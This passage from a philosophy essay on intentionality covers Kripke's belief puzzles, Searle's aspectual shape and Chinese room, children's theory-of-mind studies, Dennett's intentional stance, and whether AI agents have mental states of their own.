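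The remaining option is to credit him with both beliefs, and so with a contradiction. But even if Pierre were a leading logician, he could not find the mistake by reasoning, because he lacks a fact about geography. Kripke strengthens the point with a variation in which Pierre accepted in France only that if New York is pretty, London is pretty too. In England he accepts that London is not pretty. Anyone with these two beliefs should be able to infer that New York is not pretty, but Pierre cannot, and he would be reasoning badly if he drew that conclusion.

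The obvious Fregean reply is that "Londres" and "London" have different senses for Pierre. Kripke answers that the puzzle arises even if Pierre associates the same facts with both names. He may identify both cities as the capital of England and the home of Buckingham Palace, so long as he thinks that "Angleterre" and "England" name different countries, and that "le Palais de Buckingham" and "Buckingham Palace" name different palaces. The puzzle can also arise within one language. Peter learns that someone called Paderewski was a famous pianist. Elsewhere he hears of a Polish prime minister called Paderewski and, because he doubts that politicians have musical talent, wrongly assumes that this was a different man. Peter assents to "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist, and to "Paderewski had no musical talent" when thinking of the politician.

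This is awkward for Frege's test because Peter is rational, yet he both accepts and rejects a single English sentence. If we apply the test strictly, he has two thoughts where English has one sentence. But sense was supposed to be what speakers of a language share, and the rest of us, who know that there was only one Paderewski, have nothing corresponding to Peter's two thoughts. Peter's case suggests that no single thing can both explain what it is rational for a particular person to think and be the common meaning of a public word, as Frege wanted sense to do.

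Kripke left the puzzle unsolved, but concluded that any account of belief has to deal with it and that philosophers should meanwhile be less confident about cases like Ava's. The usual argument that names are not interchangeable in belief reports relies on disquotation. Since disquotation leads to absurdity even when no names are swapped, it may be a mistake to blame the swapping.

According to *Lewis on What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, David Lewis held that the reports "Pierre believes that London is pretty" and "Pierre believes that London is not pretty" are both true. But Lewis denied that Pierre believes either of the propositions that the sentences "London is pretty" and "London is not pretty" express. On this view, a true belief report need not state the exact content of the belief.

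That seems to be the right lesson, at least for anyone more interested in thoughts than in the word "believes". Kripke concedes that we can describe Pierre's situation completely: Pierre believes that the city he calls "Londres" is pretty and that the city he calls "London" is not. Kripke rightly objects that this description does not answer his question. But it includes two ways of thinking of one city, and without them it would be very hard to explain why Pierre cannot draw the conclusion about New York. The puzzle is a much stronger objection to counting thoughts by counting that-clauses than to the idea that people can think of one object in different ways.

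### Why possible worlds are not enough

Many philosophers and linguists would rather define content using possible worlds than senses. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. On this view, the content of a sentence is the set of worlds in which it is true, and to believe that content is to hold that the actual world is in the set.

This works well for cordates and renates. There could have been an animal with a heart and no kidneys, so "Dolly is a cordate" and "Dolly is a renate" are true in different sets of worlds and so have different contents.

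If contents are sets of worlds, what Ava believes is identical to what she does not believe. Kripke argues that a name refers to the same thing when we talk about other possible situations as when we talk about the actual one. So "Hesperus is shining" and "Phosphorus is shining" are each true in a world if and only if Venus is shining there. The two sentences are therefore true in the same worlds, and sets with the same members are the same set.

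Kripke thinks Hesperus and Phosphorus could not have been different planets, because both are Venus, and Venus could not have been a different planet from itself. Someone may object that they could have turned out to be different, since for all the early astronomers knew, there were two planets. Kripke thinks this confuses what the astronomers' knowledge left open with what could have happened. Some other planet could have shone in the morning where Venus does, but Hesperus and Phosphorus would still have been the same planet.

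Robert Stalnaker, defending the possible-worlds theory, replies that part of what Ava lacks is information about words. She has not ruled out worlds in which people use "Phosphorus" for some other planet. Alternatively, we might describe her outlook with worlds in which one planet shines in the evening and another in the morning. Either reply distinguishes her two contents, but only by bringing in how she identifies the planet, which is what a mode of presentation was meant to capture. Mathematics is even harder for the theory. "7 + 5 = 12" and "there is no largest prime number" are both true in every possible world, so the theory gives them the same content, yet a child can rationally be sure of the first and unsure of the second.

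### Aspectual shape

Frege was mainly interested in language and in contents that anyone could grasp. Searle starts instead from the mental states of particular people and animals. In his view, whenever someone thinks about or perceives a thing, they do so under some aspects and not others. He calls this aspectual shape. The aspects are essential to the state, so a belief, desire or perception that represented the same object in another way would be a different state.

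Searle's standard example is a man who wants a glass of water but does not want a glass of H2O. Water is H2O, so the same thing would satisfy both desires. But the man may never have heard of chemistry, or he may have heard that H2O is an industrial solvent and want to avoid it. In the second case, he reaches for a glass labelled "water" and pushes away one labelled "H2O", though both hold the same liquid. He wants the liquid under one aspect and fears it under the other. Perception works the same way. Someone who sees a house from the street sees it as having a certain front, while someone in the garden sees the same house differently.

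The man's behaviour suggests several ways to find out what aspect a state has. The most direct is Frege's test of whether he can rationally accept something about water that he doubts about H2O. A second is to separate the two aspects, as the labels do, and see which one he follows. A third is to look at what he infers, such as whether he expects H2O to expand when it freezes after learning that all water does. Finally, we can tell him that water is H2O. If this is news to him and he starts treating the two glasses alike, he had been thinking of one liquid in two ways.

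Aspectual shape is close to Frege's sense, but it belongs to a particular thinker's mental state, whereas a sense is an abstract object that several people can grasp and that, on Frege's view, exists whether or not anyone does. If Ava and her neighbour both think of Venus as the evening star, they have separate mental states with aspectual shapes of the same kind. Someone who finds Frege's abstract realm incredible can therefore still accept that mental states have aspectual shape. Peter's two ways of thinking about Paderewski are also less of a problem here, because an aspectual shape need not be the public meaning of a name.

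Aspectual shape also differs from intensionality. Cognition and Culture's *Children's grasp of the aspectuality of beliefs* points out that intensionality is a property of reports about beliefs. One can be present without the other. For example, Oedipus's belief had an aspectual shape, since he thought of Jocasta as his wife and not as his mother, but a *de re* report of that belief is not intensional.

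Different symbols can present an object under the same aspect. If Ava writes "Hesperus" first in pencil and then in capitals, she has used two marks but thinks of the planet in the same way. The same can be true of two words. Kripke thinks that Pierre, once he has learned both languages and reflected enough, must conclude that *heureux* and "happy" mean the same, or at least apply to the same people. He need not conclude this about *lapin* and "rabbit", since he can reasonably wonder whether they name one species or two similar ones. Peter, by contrast, has one symbol and two ways of thinking. So finding two symbols in a head, or in a language model, does not establish that there are two aspects. We have to find out what difference the symbols make to reasoning and action.

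### A dog at the wrong tree

Most of these tests rely on language, because they ask what someone accepts or how they would put it. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a case that doesn't involve language. A dog is chasing a cat, which runs towards an oak but swerves and climbs a nearby maple. The dog misses the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Malcolm agreed, but distinguished thinking this from *having the thought* that the cat went up the oak, which he believed requires language.

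Davidson asked what exactly the dog thinks. Suppose the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and the tree that the cat climbed last time. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? Does it even think of the thing as a tree? Someone who believes that a thing is a tree normally has many other beliefs, such as that it grows and that it would burn. No particular one of these is required, but Davidson thought that without many such beliefs there is no reason to call this a belief about a *tree*. A *de re* report, which says that the dog thinks, of that oak, that the cat went up it, does not avoid the problem because, as Davidson points out, it still implies that the dog has some way of picking out the oak. He concluded, partly on other grounds, that creatures without language have no beliefs.

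That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The dog quite likely does not think of the oak as the oldest tree in sight, since nothing it does depends on the ages of trees, but this rules out only one aspect. Suppose the oak stands in a large tub, and while the dog is away someone wheels it across the yard and puts another tree where it was. If the dog comes back and barks at the old spot, it was keeping track of the thing as the one in that place. If it runs to the oak, it was going by look or smell, and further trials could separate those two. English may have no word for the aspect these trials identify, since a dog's ways of sorting things are unlikely to match our vocabulary neatly.

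Psychologists have done something similar with infants. *Explicit Theory of Mind Is Even More Unified Than Previously Assumed* (Rakoczy, Bergfeld and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment by Cacchione, Schaub and Rakoczy with 14-month-olds. The toy was a soft bunny that became a carrot when turned inside out. The infants saw a bunny go into a box and later saw an experimenter take out a carrot. Those who had not met the toy before searched the box as if the bunny were still inside, while those who already knew how it worked did not. Both groups saw the same toy go in and come out, but their searching showed, without any need for speech, that only the second group knew the bunny and the carrot were one thing. That group was in the position of someone who knows that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

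Behaviour of this kind rules out some aspects, but may never leave only one. The infants may have thought of the toy as a bunny, or only as a soft thing with long ears. Further tests could separate these two, but some other description will always fit everything the infant has done so far. Searle thinks that no amount of behaviour could determine the aspect, and argues from this that aspectual shape depends on consciousness. Another view is that an infant's thought, or a dog's, may be less specific than any English sentence that could report it.

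### When children grasp that beliefs have aspects

Understanding that other people think of things under aspects is a different ability from thinking of things that way oneself. Psychologists have studied this understanding mainly by comparing it with the understanding of false belief. In a standard false-belief test, a puppet puts a toy in one box and leaves, and the experimenter moves the toy to a second box. Children of about four or older usually predict that the puppet will look in the first box. Younger children tend to say the second, where the toy is.

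In *Children's mental representation of referential relations* (1998), Apperly and Robinson tested whether such children also understand aspects. They used a dice that was also an eraser. The children could see and feel it, so they knew it was both. A puppet called Heinz only looked at it, so he could know it only as a dice.

Apperly reports that 33 of 43 five-year-olds passed a standard false-belief test. When 21 of the children were asked "Does Heinz know the dice is a rubber?", 14 correctly said no. The other 22 were asked "Does Heinz know there's a rubber in the box?", and only 3 said no. The results were nearly the same for a ball that was secretly a present for Heinz, with 15 of 21 children correct on the first kind of question and 4 of 22 on the second.

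The difficulty might be linguistic. Heinz does know, *of* the thing that is a rubber, that it is in the box, so a child who hears the question *de re* is right to say yes. Apperly therefore put the question to 33 sixth-formers aged 17 or 18. Twenty-five said that Heinz did not know there was a rubber in the box, and 30 said that he did not know there was a present. So older speakers usually hear the question *de dicto*. Apperly suspects that some of the eight who answered differently about the rubber thought a person could recognise a dice-shaped rubber by sight.

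The next experiment, with 130 children between four and seven, avoided the problem by asking what Heinz would do. Heinz looked at an ordinary rubber in one box and the dice in another, without touching either. The experimenter then explained that Heinz wanted a rubber to change a drawing's frown into a smile, and asked where he would go. The correct answer was the box with the ordinary rubber, since Heinz did not know that the dice was also a rubber. Many children got this wrong. Oktay-Gür and Rakoczy (2017) describe them as picking the wrong box, treating the boxes as equally good, or answering "both".

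Apperly's explanation is that children first learn that someone's beliefs about the world can be out of date, and only at six or seven that they can be accurate but incomplete. Heinz isn't mistaken about the dice, but he knows one thing about it and not another, and children have to connect what he knows and what he doesn't to the same object.

Rakoczy and colleagues suspected that incidental demands made the task hard. Children had to remember two objects and work out which one "a rubber" meant, since both were rubbers. So the researchers designed a task with a single object, the reversible bunny. A puppet called Susi sees the bunny go into Box 1 and leaves. The experimenter turns it inside out. Susi returns and watches "the carrot" move from Box 1 to Box 2. Children are then asked where she will look for her bunny. The right answer is Box 1, because she saw the object move but does not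 know that it was the bunny.

Of the 20 children aged four and five who took this test, 14 answered correctly on the first trial, and 15 passed a standard false-belief test. Two other groups of 20 took control versions, in which Susi was looking for the carrot or already knew about the toy's double identity. These children mostly chose Box 2, so the first group was not just pointing to Box 1 out of habit. In a second study of 23 children, scores on the bunny-type tasks and the false-belief test correlated at 0.81, and at 0.70 after controlling for age and vocabulary.

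A child might think of the toy as a carrot with a bunny hidden inside, so a third study, with 26 children, used a pen that was also a rattle and a figure called Peter who was also a firefighter. The correlations with false belief were again about 0.8. *Children exhibit different performance patterns in explicit and implicit theory of mind* (Oktay-Gür, Schulz and Rakoczy, 2018) reports that 84 children aged three to six, tested on closely matched tasks, did equally well whether or not the task involved aspects.

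Rakoczy and colleagues conclude that children acquire a single concept of belief, aspects included, at around four or five. This fits the results, but there is a simpler way to pass the bunny task. Susi last saw the bunny in Box 1 and has a false belief about where it is now. A child could predict where she will search by reasoning that nobody has shown her the bunny moving, without considering how she thinks of the carrot. The task would then be more or less a false-belief test, which would explain why it correlates with one. Children can't use this shortcut in Apperly and Robinson's earlier task, because Heinz has no false belief about where anything is, though that task may have been too hard for reasons unrelated to understanding aspects.

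Studies of intention support some caution about the early date. Intentions, like beliefs, have aspects, since Oedipus intended to marry Jocasta but did not intend to marry his mother. Proft, Schünemann and Rakoczy (2019) had children play simple games with toys that had a hidden second identity, then asked what they or another player had meant to do. The five- and six-year-olds systematically took into account how the player had thought of the toy, but the four-year-olds did not. Blomberg, Lonquich and colleagues (2025) tested whether difficult wording was the cause by giving 246 children aged four to seven a version with much simpler language. The results were similar to those of the earlier studies, so four-year-olds who can predict where Susi will look for her bunny may still not understand that she could pick up a carrot on purpose without picking up a bunny on purpose.

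## Original and derived aboutness

Defenders of Brentano usually say that printed sentences get their aboutness from the people who use them. If so, those people must have aboutness of their own. Searle thinks they obviously do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied it, and held that a thought's meaning is derived, just as a shopping list's is. Much of the argument about whether a computer could believe or understand anything depends on which of them is right.

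### A thirsty person, a French sentence and a thirsty lawn

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three remarks about thirst. Someone who has had nothing to drink all day says "I am thirsty." Someone else explains that the French sentence "J'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty." A gardener says that the lawn is thirsty, because nobody has watered it for a week.

If the person is thirsty, they have a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink, and that desire is about drinking regardless of how anyone else interprets it. This is original intentionality, which Searle calls "intrinsic". The French sentence also has a meaning, but the same string of letters could have meant something else or nothing. It means what it does because French speakers use it to express their thoughts, so its intentionality is derived. The lawn has no intentionality. The gardener talks as if it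 were thirsty because it lacks water, as a thirsty person does. Searle calls this as-if intentionality, but he doesn't count it as a kind of intentionality.

Searle calls aboutness "intrinsic" when it is neither metaphorical nor derived from the aboutness of something else. Some readers have misunderstood him because "intrinsic" can also describe a property that doesn't depend on a relation to outside things, as the Moon's mass is intrinsic but its being a satellite of the Earth is not. Searle does have doubts about whether aboutness can involve such a relation, but they are separate from what he means by "intrinsic". He doesn't think intrinsic aboutness is mysterious, and one of his examples is his own strong desire for a cold beer.

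Both derived and as-if descriptions can apply to the same machine. If a thermostat's display reads "18 degrees", the figure is about the temperature of the room because people designed the display to show it. When the owner says the thermostat "thinks" the room is too cold, this is only a manner of speaking.

Searle thinks it would be absurd to deny the difference between literal and as-if cases. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut a "highly intelligent organ" and says it can make decisions, and he doubts that anyone could seriously put those decisions on a par with the brain's. A dropped stone also behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the Earth and were following a rule about how far to fall in each second. If we took every such description literally, everything in the universe would have a mind. This is a good argument against taking them all literally, but someone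 can agree that the stone wants nothing and still deny that a thirsty person's aboutness is original.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it had stored information about what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that a computer running such a program literally understands the story, and that the program explains how people understand stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) called this view "strong AI". He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats programs as tools for studying the mind.

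To test strong AI, Searle imagined running the program himself. He is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which to him is just squiggles, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which squiggles to hand out in response to which others, and identify them only by shape. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another questions, and what he hands back answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, and to someone outside they seem as competent as the ones he gives to English questions about English stories. But he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. Since a computer running the program has nothing that he lacks, Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

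Searle (1990), in *Is the brain's mind a computer program?*, turned this into a formal argument:

1. Programs are purely formal. They specify what to do with symbols without reference to what the symbols mean.
2. Minds have contents, so that thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols according to their form is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, for having a mind.

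Searle denies that anything thinks *solely* because it runs the right program, which is a narrower conclusion than people often suppose. He says that machines can think, because brains are machines that do. He also allows that Martians might think with brains made of different stuff, and that people might one day build a thinking machine.

The Chinese room supports the third premise, and most critics have attacked the argument there. According to the systems reply, Chinese is understood not by the man but by the whole system, which includes him, the rule book, the paper and the stock of symbols. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

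A defender can say that the man's head would then contain two systems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese system with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute. He says that if having inputs, outputs and a program in between were enough, our stomachs would understand things.

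Searle is entitled to ask for a positive reason to think that the system understands. But his memorising argument assumes that if a man doesn't understand something, no part of him does. This needs a defence, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's heart is a pump, for example, but the person isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that also challenges Searle's intuition. Suppose that each of Cole's neurons were conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons would find it hard to believe that by releasing chemicals they were producing someone who understood English, but they would be. If their ignorance of English is not evidence that Cole doesn't understand it, the man's ignorance of Chinese is weak evidence that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese.

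According to the robot reply, Schank's computer lacked understanding because it had no contact with hamburgers, and it would understand if we put it in a robot with a camera and limbs that could move about, hammer nails and eat. Searle points out that this gives up strong AI, because it adds causal connections with the world to the program. People who make the robot reply can therefore accept all four steps of Searle's argument and still hold that a computer connected to the world in the right way could understand.

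Searle doesn't think the connections help. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the squiggles he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the legs. He knows none of this and goes on matching shapes, so he concludes that neither he nor the robot has any relevant intentional states. But this argument again relies on what the man knows. If a symbol is about hamburgers because it is causally connected to them, that connection exists whether or not he knows about it.

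Searle has another argument for the third premise, which doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. In it, the man gets bored and decides to interpret the squiggles as chess moves, while a woman looking through the window interprets them as predictions about the stock market. Searle says the possible interpretations are unlimited, so the form of the symbols can't determine what they are about. He thinks the premise also applies to neural networks, because a gymnasium full of people who speak only English could carry out a network's operations without any of them learning Chinese.

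Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that the third premise begs the question. Someone who waves a magnet in a dark room sees no light, but light is still electromagnetic radiation, and perhaps semantics will likewise turn out to consist of syntax. Searle answered that radiation has physical effects, whereas symbols considered purely formally have none. That is true, but the dispute is about running programs, which organise physical causes in particular ways. Searle would need to show that no such organisation could be enough for understanding.

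Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, also rejects the third premise, at least for subjects where there is a fact about which answers are correct. Someone could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book could list all the answers, so the rule book must contain a general method of multiplying. For such subjects, Choi treats meaning as the selection and ordering of operations that gives correct outputs. Choi is right about the rule book, but Searle never denied that a program could contain a general method, only that following one amounts to knowing what the symbols stand for. Under Choi's definition of meaning, that question cannot be raised. The definition also assumes that the squiggles are about numbers, since otherwise the answers could not be correct or incorrect.

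### The intentional stance

Dennett disputes the second premise. He agrees that people have thoughts about things, but denies that these thoughts have original content in Searle's sense.

Dennett starts from three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume the thing will do what it was built to do, for example that an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. Most people play against a chess computer this way, because they don't know what its circuits are doing but can expect it to protect its queen.

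On Dennett's view, something has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well, over a wide range of circumstances, by attributing beliefs and desires to it. This gives him an answer to Searle's example of the stone. We can already predict the stone's fall from the law of falling bodies, so we gain nothing by adding that the stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth, and the stone does nothing else that this supposed desire could help us predict.

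Since we choose whether to adopt a stance, Dennett's view can make beliefs sound like a convenient fiction. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* notes that critics have attacked this side of his work, often intemperately. In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett argued that although we choose the stance, we don't choose whether it succeeds. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A five-cell shape called a glider drifts diagonally across the grid. Someone who knows about gliders can say at a glance where one will be in a hundred steps, while someone who doesn't must recalculate every cell. The rule mentions only cells, but anyone who ignores the glider misses a pattern that is really there.

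Dennett thought that beliefs are patterns in what people do. Suppose a woman tells her husband on the telephone how nice it is that he is bringing his boss to dinner, and asks him to pick up some wine. A neighbour who overhears her can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian who knew all the physics could make the same prediction by tracking an enormous number of particles, but without the notions of belief and desire, it would have no idea how the neighbour managed it.

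### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett's main argument against original aboutness begins with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine's coin-testing device into an internal state that Dennett calls Q, which we can interpret as "a quarter is here now". A worthless metal disc, or slug, sometimes does the same. We call that a mistake, but only because the people who make and own the machine want it to detect quarters. Nothing inside the device makes it a quarter-detector rather than a quarter-or-slug-detector.

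Now suppose that someone ships the machine, unaltered, to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as American quarters, and standard vending machines can't tell the two apart. If the local soft-drinks company chose the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the same physical state means "a quarter-balboa is here now", and an American quarter causes a mistake. The state's meaning has changed because the machine's use has changed. If the machine arrived through a shipping error, its state means nothing until somebody puts it to use.

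Very few people find this disturbing. The philosopher Jerry Fodor told Dennett that the example was irrelevant to minds because a vending machine has only derived intentionality. Dennett's controversial step was to apply the same reasoning to people. Suppose a planet has animals called schmorses, which only a biologist with special equipment could tell from horses. Jones, who has seen horses all his life, travels there without knowing it and sees a schmorse. Does he falsely believe he is seeing a horse, or truly believe he is seeing one of the local animals? Most people feel there must be an answer, even if we can't discover it. Dennett thought that once we have described Jones's history, behaviour and new surroundings, there may be nothing left to discover.

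The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the vending machine has only one relevant state and does almost nothing with it. Jones connects the animal in front of him with what he remembers about horses, what he expects to happen if he offers it a carrot, and what he would say if a biologist corrected him. These connections rule out many interpretations that remain open for the machine. Dennett can still reply that they reduce the number of interpretations without guaranteeing that exactly one remains.

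### The survival robot

Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to lie unconscious in a capsule until 2401. Your grandchildren will be long dead, and you can't count on later descendants to look after you. If you keep the capsule in a fixed building, it might be in the way when somebody decides to build a motorway. So you put it inside a giant robot that can move away from danger and find its own energy.

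Since you can't give it instructions while you are unconscious, the robot has to make its own plans. It will meet other robots that have their own sleepers, and must decide whether to compete or cooperate with them. It can monitor its internal states and report what it takes them to mean. You gave it one goal, to preserve you, but it will adopt others in pursuit of that goal, some of which may take a century to achieve. It could also go wrong, for example if another robot persuades it to give up its mission and serve some other cause.

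According to Searle and Fodor, this robot only acts as if it planned and decided, because all its aboutness comes from its role as your protector. Dennett replied that we are in the same position. Richard Dawkins had described organisms as survival machines that natural selection built to carry genes into the future. We can ignore our genes' interests, as the robot can come to ignore yours, but those interests explain why we have minds at all. If the robot's aboutness is derived because its design serves your purposes, then ours is derived from natural selection. Natural selection doesn't represent anything, and Dennett saw this as an advantage because the derivation then ends in a mindless process, which has no meanings whose origin needs explaining.

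"Derived" means something different for sentences than for evolved minds. A French sentence gets its meaning from people who already have thoughts with that meaning. Natural selection has no thoughts, so it can't give anything meaning in that way. It explains how creatures with thoughts came to exist. Searle can accept that explanation and still hold that those thoughts don't depend on anyone's use of them, which is all he meant by "intrinsic".

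Searle goes further and denies that natural selection gives anything a purpose. He thinks the heart pumps blood but has no function apart from the importance we attach to its doing so. Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, objects that aeroplane wings would then really be for flying but eagles' wings would not. On Searle's view, a biologist who thought eagles' wings were racks for displaying feathers would be no further from the truth than one who thought they were for flight. Dennett also asks what Searle would say about a spider whose nervous system has one state that varies with the position of a fly and another that varies with the best route to it. Searle admits that some animals are marginal cases, but he holds that a creature is either conscious or not. So the spider's states are either really about the fly or not about it at all, and Dennett thinks Searle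 gives us no way to find out which.

I think Searle is right that coming from natural selection doesn't make our aboutness derived in his sense. But the robot's engineers explain why it has its states in the same way that natural selection explains why we have ours, so being built by engineers isn't enough to make the robot's aboutness derived either. By the year 2200, nobody is using or interpreting the robot's internal map, and the robot would drive into a ravine if the map were wrong. To treat the robot differently, Searle has to rely on the Chinese room or on a connection between aboutness and consciousness.

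The philosopher Fred Dretske took a position between the two. He told Dennett that an artefact might acquire original intentionality by learning, but could not have it when it was created. Dennett saw no reason to require learning. If trial and error within a lifetime can give an internal state a meaning of its own, trial and error over many generations should be able to do the same for states an animal is born with.

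### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson also thought that people believe whatever a good interpreter would take them to believe, but he started from language. He imagined an interpreter who doesn't know the language of the people around him and notices that Kurt accepts the sentence "Es regnet" when it is raining near him. Whether Kurt accepts the sentence depends on both what it means and what he believes about the weather, and the interpreter can't work out either without knowing the other.

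Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings and mostly consistent. The interpreter can then conclude that "Es regnet" probably means that it is raining, and test this against the other things Kurt says. Mistakes are still possible, but only against a background of agreement. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail by and says "Look at that handsome yawl." A yawl is a similar two-masted boat with one mast in a different position. The friend may use the word "yawl" for what others call a ketch if he has a clear view and knows about boats, but if he is squinting into the sun, he has probably misjudged the position of the mast.

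Davidson thought interpreters could not do without charity, because a creature whose noises and movements no interpreter could make sense of as largely true and reasonable would have no beliefs at all. He also thought there is nothing more to what a speaker means and believes than a fully informed interpreter could learn. This brings him close to Dennett, but Davidson denied that creatures without language have beliefs, whereas Dennett was willing to attribute a few to a frog. They also differ in that Davidson took each belief or desire that causes an action to be a particular physical event, although he thought no strict laws connect the mental descriptions with the physical ones.

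Both philosophers can explain aspectual shape without appealing to anything private. An interpreter who treated "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" as interchangeable for Ava would keep misinterpreting her, since she says different things about them and would look for them at different times. Both would deny that a difference in aspect exists if it would not affect anything the thinker might say or do.

### A machine that looks everything up

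Ned Block's objection is that a system could behave perfectly and have no mind. Imagine that a team of programmers has written down every sensible typed conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine would reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, but it only searches a list. Block thought that it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence in its replies belonged to the programmers.

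Nobody could build a table with one response for each possible conversation. Choi calculates its size for conversations of only 100 words, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000^100, or 10^400, such conversations, and a 100-word response takes about 1,300 bits. The table would therefore need roughly 10^403 bits, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

Dennett could therefore say that anything we actually meet that converses so well is not using a lookup table. This is a good reason to keep treating conversation as *evidence* of a mind, but Block is attacking a claim about what it is to have a mind. If believing something just is being well described by the intentional stance, the machine has beliefs, however large it would have to be.

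An interpretationist might respond that attributing beliefs to the machine predicts its replies but doesn't explain them, because the table explains them. That seems right. Choi's measure of intelligence similarly compares the number of different things a system can do with the length of its complete description, so the table scores almost zero. But both responses depend on how the machine works inside. I think Block's example shows that behaviour alone doesn't settle whether something has beliefs. It doesn't show that the other requirement must be consciousness, since a system that worked out its answers would also differ from the table.

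### Rival interpretations

Dennett imagines a case in which two interpretations explain people's behaviour equally well. People who live near marshes use the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas, and every sample they have met was methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another explosive gas, and they call it "glug". They are wrong if the word means methane and right if it means any gas of that general kind. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done so far favours either reading. Dennett concludes that before they learn some chemistry, there is no fact about which they mean.

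Quine had gone further, arguing that a foreign word we translate as "rabbit" could just as well mean "undetached part of a rabbit" if we adjusted our translation of other words to match. Searle finds this absurd, because he knows he means rabbits and not parts of them when he says "rabbit". He thinks a theory is refuted if it implies that there is no such fact about his own meaning.

Davidson compared the different interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature without contradiction. The comparison works when two interpretations differ only in how much they attribute to what a speaker means and how much to what the speaker believes, as they may with the yawl. It doesn't help when they give different predictions about what somebody will do next. Dennett accepted that this could happen. Two interpreters might find different patterns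 in one person, each with its own errors, and there might be no deeper fact about which had found the person's real beliefs.

How often a system's states fit more than one interpretation matters more than whether they can. Dennett pointed out that a simple thermostat could be connected to a water tank instead of a boiler, so that the state we had interpreted as "too cold" would mean "too low". Each time we give it another sensor or another thing to control, fewer alternative interpretations fit. He also made a four-by-four crossword with two complete solutions, which is hard even at that size and would be far harder with a full-sized puzzle. Similarly, Searle's woman at the window could read a few squiggles as stock-market predictions, but it would be much harder to do so for years without changing her code each time a new squiggle arrived.

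That leaves some indeterminacy, which is not obviously a defect. It seems more plausible that no fact settled whether "glug" included acetylene than that a hidden fact settled it before anyone had heard of either gas. The rabbit case is harder to accept. If the theory does imply that Searle doesn't determinately mean rabbits, most people will agree with Searle that he does.

### Do borrowed goals rule out a mind?

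In November 2026 an article from The Conversation, which the ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, republished, argued that AI agents have no mental states because their goals come from people. Its author thinks that this question comes before the question of consciousness, since many theories of consciousness ask which of a system's mental states are conscious and so assume that it has some. The argument runs roughly as follows:

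1. Mental states are about things, as Brentano held.
2. Perceiving or thinking about something is a task that we perform, with the goal of picking out some part of the world.
3. So only something with goals of its own has mental states.
4. The goals that ultimately drive an AI agent come from the people who program and instruct it.
5. So AI agents have no mental states.

The author acknowledges that agents devise unexpected sub-goals, but calls these "literally meaningless" apart from the human aims they serve. A footballer's sub-goal of getting past a defender, for example, makes no sense without the larger goal of scoring. According to the article, living things can have goals of their own because their mental activity grows out of the processes that continually rebuild their bodies and keep them alive. The author accepts that AI could one day be conscious, but thinks it would have to be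 a form of artificial life.

The second step is doubtful. Looking for a friend in a crowd is a task, but a tune can come into someone's head when they are trying to think about something else. Ava's belief that Hesperus is a bright object in the sky continues through dreamless sleep without her doing anything. A defender could say that Ava's brain does the task for her, but then the goal belongs to a part of her or to the process that shaped that part, and it is no longer clear why the goal has to be her own.

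Even if thinking requires goals, it matters whether "goals of its own" means goals that the thinker *has* or goals that the thinker *originated*. The footballer's sub-goal depends on his wanting to score, wherever that desire came from. His coach may have given it to him, and other people invented the game. Someone shopping from a list her husband wrote still has beliefs about where the butter is.

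Dennett's survival robot raises the same difficulty. Its builder gave it its ultimate goal, so the fourth step implies that it has no mental states, even if it spends centuries looking for fuel and negotiating with other robots. But natural selection gave us hunger and fear without our choosing them, so if a goal must have no outside origin, people fail the test too. The robot passes if its goal only has to govern what it does now, without anyone directing it.

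The article's answer would be that our goals come from keeping ourselves alive, whereas an AI agent's processing has no such connection with the hardware it runs on. People and present-day agents do differ in this way. But the survival robot finds its own energy and avoids damage so that it can protect you. If this gives it goals of its own, it can have them even though people designed it and chose its purpose. If it doesn't, because the robot isn't continually rebuilding its own body as an animal does, the objection is that the robot isn't alive, not that its goals are borrowed.

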